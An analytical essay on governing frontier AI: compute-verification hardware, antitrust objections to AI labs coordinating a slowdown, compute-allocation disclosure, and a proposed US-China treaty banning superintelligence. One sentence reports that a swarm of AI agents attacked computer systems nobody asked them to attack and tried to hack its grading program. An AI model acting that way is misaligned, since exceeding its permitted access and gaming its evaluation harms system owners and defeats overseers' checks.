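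*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes the device, known as a FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits inside a sealed case with the AI chip and handles all the data going in and out. If anyone opens the case, a separate mechanism erases the device's secret keys. The processor could sign a statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10^26 operations to train, without disclosing the actual number.

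### What is ready and what is not

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections and cameras | Could start at once |
| Interviews and whistle-blower programmes | Need relatively little preparation |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering work but no new science |
| Sensors and network devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
| One version of FlexHEG, added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart |
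| Counting operations inside the chip | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more for wide use, in an estimate that Ansari cites |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | No prototype |

These are informed guesses, since nobody has run any of the newer methods across a whole data centre. Harack and colleagues think that governments cannot reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years with serious effort. They say the cost and difficulty of network devices at full scale are still unclear. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. AI systems that write software may shorten some of this work, but they will do less to speed up replacing chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

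Unfortunately, the methods that are ready tend to reveal the most. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments that wanted an agreement next year could have one by letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. They would have to rely on managed access to protect secrets, as chemical companies do, but the secrets would be worth far more than those of chemical companies. A company that objected to early inspections on these grounds might well be protecting its market position, but its objection would also be valid.

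### Who would hold the keys

A FlexHEG could just report on a chip, or it could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs until the model passes a safety test. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie propose for setting these rules, a change takes effect only when every member of a small group of approvers has signed it with a secret digital key. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one key. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old one.

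A veto over new rules would let each approver block rules aimed at its own industry. It would also give a country that is behind in AI some bargaining power, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group never gave its customers. But a veto would make bad rules as hard to change as good ones. If the original threshold kept newcomers out, a single approver with a leading AI industry could refuse to raise it.

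The expiry date makes the veto more dangerous, because one approver could eventually shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. But with only three approvers, two form a majority and could threaten the third with a shutdown by withholding their signatures.

Voting would remove the individual veto. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state could block it alone only if it held at least four. Any seven votes could then pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by the holders of the other three, so major states would probably insist on a veto. Aarne and Petrie add that large multinational companies might have enough influence to obtain votes of their own. Incumbents could then vote on what their competitors' chips may do, and it is hard to see how such an agreement could rebut the charge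 that it is a cartel.

Some designs limit these powers. Each chip might regularly need a new operating licence, which any one of several major states could issue, so a user would lose its compute only if all of them refused. Baker and colleagues describe another system in which a country licenses its own chips and the inspectors can see the licences but not refuse them. Chips could also have a permanent "bill of rights" that allowed computing in small clusters, though this would be technically very difficult to build into early versions. Another option is rules that can only be loosened, which would protect buyers but leave no way to respond to a newly discovered danger.

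There is a further argument for devices that only report. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two states. Let *W* be the value of winning the race relative to keeping the agreement, *r* the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Keeping the agreement is better if

W × (1 − r) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk is 10 per cent, *p* must stay below about 0.74. If devices only report, the other state can respond as soon as it discovers the breach, which keeps *p* closer to a half. If devices enforce rules, a state that had secretly defeated its own locks could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, which makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are. Still, reporting seems to be more stable than enforcement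 and to give governments less power over users.

### What the technology cannot settle

Keeping a company's work secret does not make the rules fair. A proof that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations works equally well whether the threshold exists to prevent a disaster or to preserve someone's lead. A pass-or-fail proof would even help an ordinary cartel, because members could detect cheating without exchanging the kind of sales figures that helped convict the DRAM makers.

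Governments could also use built-in controls against chip buyers. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because whoever can disable the chips gains leverage that many states will not accept. Countries that only buy chips would also lack a way out that chip-making countries have. Aarne and Petrie note that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing them without the controls.

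Petrie and colleagues answer that a device set up only to report gives governments no new coercive power. That is true when the device is installed, but a software update can later make it enforce rules, so a buyer has to trust whoever signs the updates for as long as it uses the chip. The buyer could insist on a simpler device that is physically unable to stop the chip, but then a cheat's chips would keep running too.

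## The AI companies' plan to slow down together, and the antitrust objection

In 2026 several of the companies that would have to accept such checks asked for a slowdown. They wanted the leading AI developers to agree on a pace and let outsiders confirm that everyone kept to it. The makers of memory chips had also agreed to hold back and had a way to catch members who broke the agreement. Four customers went to court six days after the main AI proposal appeared.

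### Calls for restraint, June to September

By late June Anthropic had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, as set out in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked the G7 leaders in June for an American-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

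On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

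The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
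3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. The antitrust problem is mostly with the second step, because a company can decide on the first by itself and the third is up to governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working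 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, so some apparently wanted more than a narrow waiver for conversations. A broad exemption could let companies agree on when to release their next models, whereas a narrow waiver could let their engineers warn one another about a dangerous behaviour.

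### Why a good motive is not enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether the agreement was justified. These normally include agreements to fix prices or limit output, because such agreements rarely help customers. A court that saw a pause as a limit on output could therefore condemn it without hearing the evidence on AI risk.

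Competitors can also break antitrust law by agreeing to slow innovation, even if they don't agree on prices or output. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled and promised to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler revealed the arrangement and paid nothing. These companies delayed something that made their products safer, whereas the AI companies say they would delay something dangerous. The European case also shows why an American waiver would not be enough for companies that sell in Europe.

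The companies might do better under the rule of reason, though probably not by arguing that competition is unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers used that argument to defend a ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics, saying that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a judge to decide otherwise for their own profession.

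AI companies might get around this precedent in two ways, though neither is certain to work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. The companies could also argue that their product can't exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court accepted this argument about college sport in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) and applied the rule of reason to limits on televised football, but still found the limits illegal. An AI company would have to explain why it could not make a safe model without an agreement on when its competitors release theirs.

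### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on who promises what to whom. Felstead starts from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger was under control.

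| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Competitors can carry on |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
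| Formal agreement | The companies promise one another to stop | High, and possibly illegal per se | Years of lawsuits, even if the companies win |
| Legal mandate | A statute requires developers to stop when a model passes a certain level of ability | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Signing separate contracts with a shared auditor might protect AI companies from antitrust claims less than it appears to. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organised a boycott of discount warehouse stores by toy makers, although it had dealt with each toy maker separately. Each had agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too. AI companies would presumably sign with the auditor on the same understanding, since none of them wants to stop alone.

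A credible pause requires a clear commitment, a duty for companies to notify one another, verification and some penalty for cheating. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The chip makers' exchange of sales data served as evidence against them for the same reason. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to recommend vague promises and no enforcement. That is close to the voluntary pause that Anthropic says would achieve little.

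### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying customers nationwide, and are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, the other chiefs' replies as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies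 knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent.

The critics do not claim that the companies are faking their fears. Their legal argument does not require it, because after *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief in the danger is not much of a defence. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

No court has found that any of this amounts to an agreement. Supporting an essay is much weaker than promising to delay a particular model, and Amodei's essay set no common limit or date. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough alone. Lehane's remark is probably their best evidence because it describes actual joint work, though working together on safety tests would be very different from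 agreeing on a pace of development. Plaintiffs would also have to show that progress was slower than it would otherwise have been, and that this cost subscribers money.

As of the last update to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), on 3 October, the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet sue on other customers' behalf. The court seems not to have ruled on the merits since.

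The suit shows that even if the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute, customers and state attorneys general could still sue. It may also discourage other companies from asking whether a plan is legal, if asking becomes evidence of guilt.

### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment by six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

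The Accord fell far short of a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A promise to hold audits doesn't limit anyone's output, so the Accord looks much less like a cartel than Amodei's second step, but it also does much less about the danger he described. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, dismissed the Accord, calling the technology industry's efforts to regulate itself "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

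A White House ceremony also gives the companies no immunity if they go further. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their buying programme. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval was no defence without authority from Congress.

The companies have reportedly also considered an industry body to set safety standards. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such bodies, since a common standard can help buyers, but members have abused them. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving a plastic rival, which they said was a fire hazard. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer which organised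 the vote could be liable under antitrust law. An AI standards body would need voting rules that stop the largest companies from packing a vote in this way. It would also need members who have no product to sell.

### The November outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moves from private coordination towards law. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators.

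The change largely resolves the antitrust objection, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but it leaves the suspicion that the leading company is helping to write rules for its competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### Whose interests the plan serves

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, had made a similar charge three days after the September essay. He said that companies asking for regulation are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that if they also want an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI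 Frontier*, likewise call the request for an exemption a ruse.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, written before the September plan, makes the familiar argument that Anthropic can afford compliance costs that a start-up with ten employees cannot. This objection is weaker if the rules cover only a handful of frontier companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but criticises the plan. He argues that all of the plan's proposals happen to help Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. The government puts supervisors in banks' offices and can impose enormous fines, but an evaluator who works at Anthropic's invitation, for a fraction of what its employees earn, will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects a relationship like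 the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

Amodei helped the critics when he wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is sensible for a safety agreement, since no leader would sign away its position. But if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and the companies in second and third place give up their chance to overtake it. The support of three of them is therefore some evidence of real concern, although they could also save a lot of money on research.

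Others doubt that a cartel could form. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join one and that technology executives compete by habit. A large company outside the agreement would gain customers while the others held back, and Chinese developers would also be outside it. But the chip makers were fierce competitors too, and they kept prices up for about four years. Hoffman's point may weaken the safety plan more than it weakens the critics' objection, because a private slowdown that Meta can ignore would be hard to sustain for any purpose.

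People also disagree about whether safety work needs an exemption. Altman evidently thought much of this work could start under existing law, and he is probably right about sharing test methods or warning a competitor about a security flaw. Felstead thinks legal uncertainty still discourages useful cooperation, and wants a narrow mechanism that companies cannot use as cover for ordinary collusion. An earlier Lawfare article suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

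Regulators could clarify some of this without Congress. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for competitors who work together, to replace guidelines from 2000 that they had withdrawn. The agencies could use the new guidance to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a safety agreement, but it would not bind the courts or stop private lawsuits.

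### Publishing how companies use their chips

The companies also need a way to measure a slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring how each company divides its compute between improving AI and everything else. The two also helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI.

Each company would first log every job its chips do, including who started it, on which chips, for how long and with what data or model. It would then convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and employees would sort the jobs into categories. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also made them safer. The proposal gives an example of what a company might report without a slowdown:

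| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Serving customers in ways that feed back into training | 2% |

The first and last rows add up to the 66 per cent that goes into better models. In the slowdown example, that share falls to 20 per cent and the share for customers rises to 51 per cent.

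This would be an odd cartel, because ordinary cartels sell less. Here the compute for serving customers would rise 2.7-fold, which might well make existing models cheaper. Customers would lose by getting better models later, and that is the injury the Buist plaintiffs allege. The companies could still profit. Suppose one with 1.5 million H100-equivalents moved 46 per cent of them from research to customers, and each earned 2 dollars an hour. That would bring in

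690,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $12 billion a year.

No company could safely make this change alone, because its competitors would overtake it. An agreement would remove that risk, so the companies have a financial reason to want one even if they are also frightened.

Limiting the share of its compute that a company can use for capabilities research also favours companies with a lot of compute. Going by Epoch AI's estimates of their total compute at the end of 2025, a 20 per cent limit would have allowed OpenAI about 350,000 H100-equivalents for this research and SpaceXAI about 120,000. A company could also get around the limit by adding compute. If its total rose 3.3-fold, 20 per cent of the new total would equal 66 per cent of the old one.

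Companies would publish the breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a description of, say, 30 projects that they had classified as not improving capabilities. Someone would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to come up. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one of the 30 came from it would be

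1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be about 45 per cent per report, and it would take five reports, or ten weeks, to reach 95 per cent. These figures hold only if a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description, so an auditor would need to see the underlying work.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, staff could hide work from them, and a company could rent chips elsewhere or stretch the definition of safety research. They think auditors could use extra checks to keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities work might be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it reported.

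The proposal would have companies first report under SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and later move to financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties. Chief executives who could be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it.

### What competitors would learn

A report every two weeks would be useful to competitors. With an estimate of a company's total compute, they could calculate its research budget. A sudden rise in capabilities research could mean a large training run had begun, and a shift of compute towards serving customers could mean a new model was nearly ready. The sampled projects would reveal less of commercial value, because they come only from the work that is not supposed to improve capabilities.

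Combining the companies' figures would hide some of this, but the industry is almost too small for it to work. For many years the American antitrust agencies treated data exchanges among hospitals and other health-care providers as safe if an outside party collected the figures, they were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any total. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023 because they thought it too permissive. The five large AI companies would fail even the old test, because OpenAI had about 28 per cent of their combined compute at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind about 26 per cent. A combined figure would also not show which company had cheated, which is the purpose of the monitoring.

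Delaying the figures has a similar drawback. Competitors can learn little about a company's next release from figures that are six months old, but a company that cheats also gets a six-month head start, and an agreement lasts only if the others find out in time.

An independent auditor is a better solution. It could see each company's logs every two weeks, announce only whether the company had kept to the limit, and publish the full breakdown a year later. Competitors would then learn quickly whether anyone was cheating, but not what anyone was working on. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor until the breakdown appeared, so Karpf's questions about who pays the evaluators would matter even more. It would be safer for a public body to appoint the auditor and charge the companies a fee than to let each company choose its own.

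### Would the proposed protections work?

A statute is the most important of them. It would bind companies that refuse to join, including Meta, and a company could challenge a regulator's decision in court. But antitrust law does not stop AI companies from lobbying together to capture the statute while Congress is writing it. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could lawfully campaign together for laws that hurt truckers, even if they intended the harm. Public hearings give critics a chance to object, which a private meeting does not, but critics with fewer lobbyists than the companies are at a disadvantage.

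Limiting the rules to the largest developers, an option that Dean and Larsen discuss in an appendix, would spare the ten-person start-up. It could even help smaller competitors catch up while the leaders slowed down. But Anthropic warned in its June essay that a slowdown which lets the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Regulators would therefore be under pressure, for safety reasons, to extend the rules to each company that gets close to the frontier, just as it becomes a serious competitor. A fair rule would at least let a newcomer build a model as capable as the ones the leaders already sell, under the same safety requirements.

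The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a model for government supervision. It lets competitors make government-sponsored agreements for national defence, and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anti-competitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep transcripts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No administration is known to have used it to slow down a technology, and it is unclear whether a court would accept that as national defence. Having officials in the room would make it harder for companies to discuss prices, but it would be less of a safeguard if the government itself wanted to protect the leading companies, for example from Chinese competitors.

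An expiry date would force the companies to justify the arrangement again. The exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks had one, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because of a government shutdown, although nobody had decided that it was no longer needed. If a slowdown could end like that, companies would prepare to race beforehand, as Dean Rusk feared states would if the Non-Proliferation Treaty expired. Congress could reduce this danger by having only the companies' permission to coordinate expire every two years. The safety limits that bind them would stay in force until a regulator found, on published evidence, that they could be relaxed.

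## Proposals for a monitoring treaty led by the United States and China

An American law would not bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, and American companies are reluctant to slow down while those developers carry on. Some people who want a halt have therefore proposed a treaty that begins with the American and Chinese governments. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It has 15 articles, with notes on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026.

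The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, but acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

### Which training runs would be legal

Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and nobody could go above 10^24. A lower ceiling of 10^23 would apply to post-training, which means further training of a finished model. All training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect would count as post-training.

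Suppose a university has 200 Nvidia H100s in a monitored data centre, running at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. Together they perform

200 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 2 × 10^17 operations per second.

| What the university wants to do | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small new model for 12 hours | 9 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| Train a new model for 30 days | 5 × 10^23 | Legal if inspectors approve |
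| Spend the same 30 days improving an existing open model | 5 × 10^23 | Illegal |
| Train a new model for 90 days | 1.5 × 10^24 | Illegal |

Leading companies passed these limits years ago. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and would have needed permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took three times the proposed maximum, and GPT-4 took roughly 20 times. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025.

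To get permission, a developer would have to show its code and data to the staff of a new agency called the Coalition Technical Body. The developer could use only training techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The agency could exempt safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

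### Chips and research

Within 120 days, anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared data centre. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days, and nobody could move chips without the agency's approval. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

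The limit is so low because 10^24 operations is not much for a modern data centre. At the speed in the example, 16 H100s would need two years to reach it, but 1,000 would need only 12 days. The MIRI draft suggests that intelligence agencies might miss a site with 1,000 chips and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. A hidden site could therefore break the ban before anyone noticed. Members would have to offer asylum to informers, who might be the best way to find the smaller sites.

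Limits on chips would also stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training over many small sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. The agency would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest, which members could not fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Scher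 and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the ban last.

One of the draft's assumptions is outdated. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not yet do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later Amodei wrote that AI systems were helping to build their successors. Inspectors would now also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

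### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agency and act only by consensus. Its members would be the United States and China, "initially and perhaps ultimately" in MIRI's words.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Changing a training threshold | The agency's director in an emergency, but the Council must approve within 30 days |
| Exempting a kind of training | The director, unless a Council member vetoes it |
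| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | The Council |
| Limiting the world's yearly production of AI chips | The Council |
| Allowing sales of chipmaking equipment | The Council |
| Appointing or dismissing the director | The Council |
| Amending the treaty, including to end the ban | The Council |

Other countries could join the treaty, and the proposal calls for as many as possible to do so. Seats on the Council would be negotiated and would probably go to states with a lot of power or some leverage over AI development. The Council could also invite selected members to its debates. Ordinary members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on the result. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably not be a formal member. Under the proposal, it could declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors,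 as it does for its nuclear plants.

The draft's notes compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and none has a veto. The proposed agency's director would also have less protection than José Bustani had at the OPCW, since two governments could dismiss the director without consulting anyone else. The director also couldn't withhold inspection reports from a powerful member, as Bustani said he had done, because the United States and China would receive everything the agency learned.

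Short-notice inspections would favour the two powers too. Unlike challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so under the draft's wording either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, as well as its own spies and satellites, while most other members would have to trust the two powers.

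The treaty has no expiry date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For most countries, leaving would mean giving up advanced AI. It's unclear who would enforce this requirement against the United States or China.

### Countries outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that stayed out. They would also need the agency's permission to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011 and is still used to make chips for many cars and appliances. Non-members could rent monitored chips in member countries, although members could stop this as well.

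If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes to disable its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it would decide by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

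A country could avoid all this by joining, just as countries can avoid the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions by joining that treaty. Unlike the convention's members, however, it would then be subject to limits that two other governments could change without its consent.

### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their own proposal. The world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the powers to centralise chips, monitor training runs and track researchers.

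They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. On authoritarianism, they respond that if a company managed to build a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Under the treaty, shared control by several governments, narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse, while a race offers few such protections.

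This is a good argument for a ban if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who expects progress to level off, or thinks companies will learn to control their models in time, would see a ban as accepting large, certain losses to avoid a small risk. The argument is weaker support for a council of two, because governments could ban superintelligence and still give more countries a vote.

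### Why two countries might have to go first

The proposals start with the United States and China mainly because nobody else can stop the race. Together, the two countries have most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

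Large groups with vetoes are also slow. If each Council member independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to an urgent change, two members would both agree 81 per cent of the time, and ten would all agree only about 35 per cent. Vetoes of this kind have kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from taking effect.

The United States and China could keep the authority to lower a threshold in an emergency while a wider group of members voted on exemptions, amendments and the budget. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as more responsive and flexible, but that justifies letting it act quickly better than it justifies letting it amend the treaty.

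Critics could object that Washington and Beijing would become joint gatekeepers of compute. Their rivalry offers some protection, because each would be quick to expose rules that favoured the other, but not where their interests coincide. For example, both might prefer that India keep renting compute and never make its own chips. The Council's power to limit chip production is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves the treaty, but such limits would also raise the value of the chips that the big American companies already own.

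### Would an equal ban be fair?

The ban itself treats countries more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. It would also require sacrifices that cartel members don't usually agree to. American companies would have to stop the research that matters most to their growth, and China would give up its chance to overtake them.

Even so, the leading companies would keep the models they had already built. OpenAI could go on selling models trained with far more compute than the 10^24 limit allows, but a newcomer in Brazil could not train a comparable one. The newcomer could still compete by running an open model and making small improvements to it, but the best closed models would have no new rivals. The draft does not require the owners of those models to license them. A treaty that shuts out new rivals could at least require licensing on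 regulated terms.

The freeze on chip research would also be unequal, because Chinese chip makers are behind TSMC. If the freeze covered research that only copied what TSMC can already do, China would be agreeing to stay behind. China would surely ask for an exception, and the United States could veto it.

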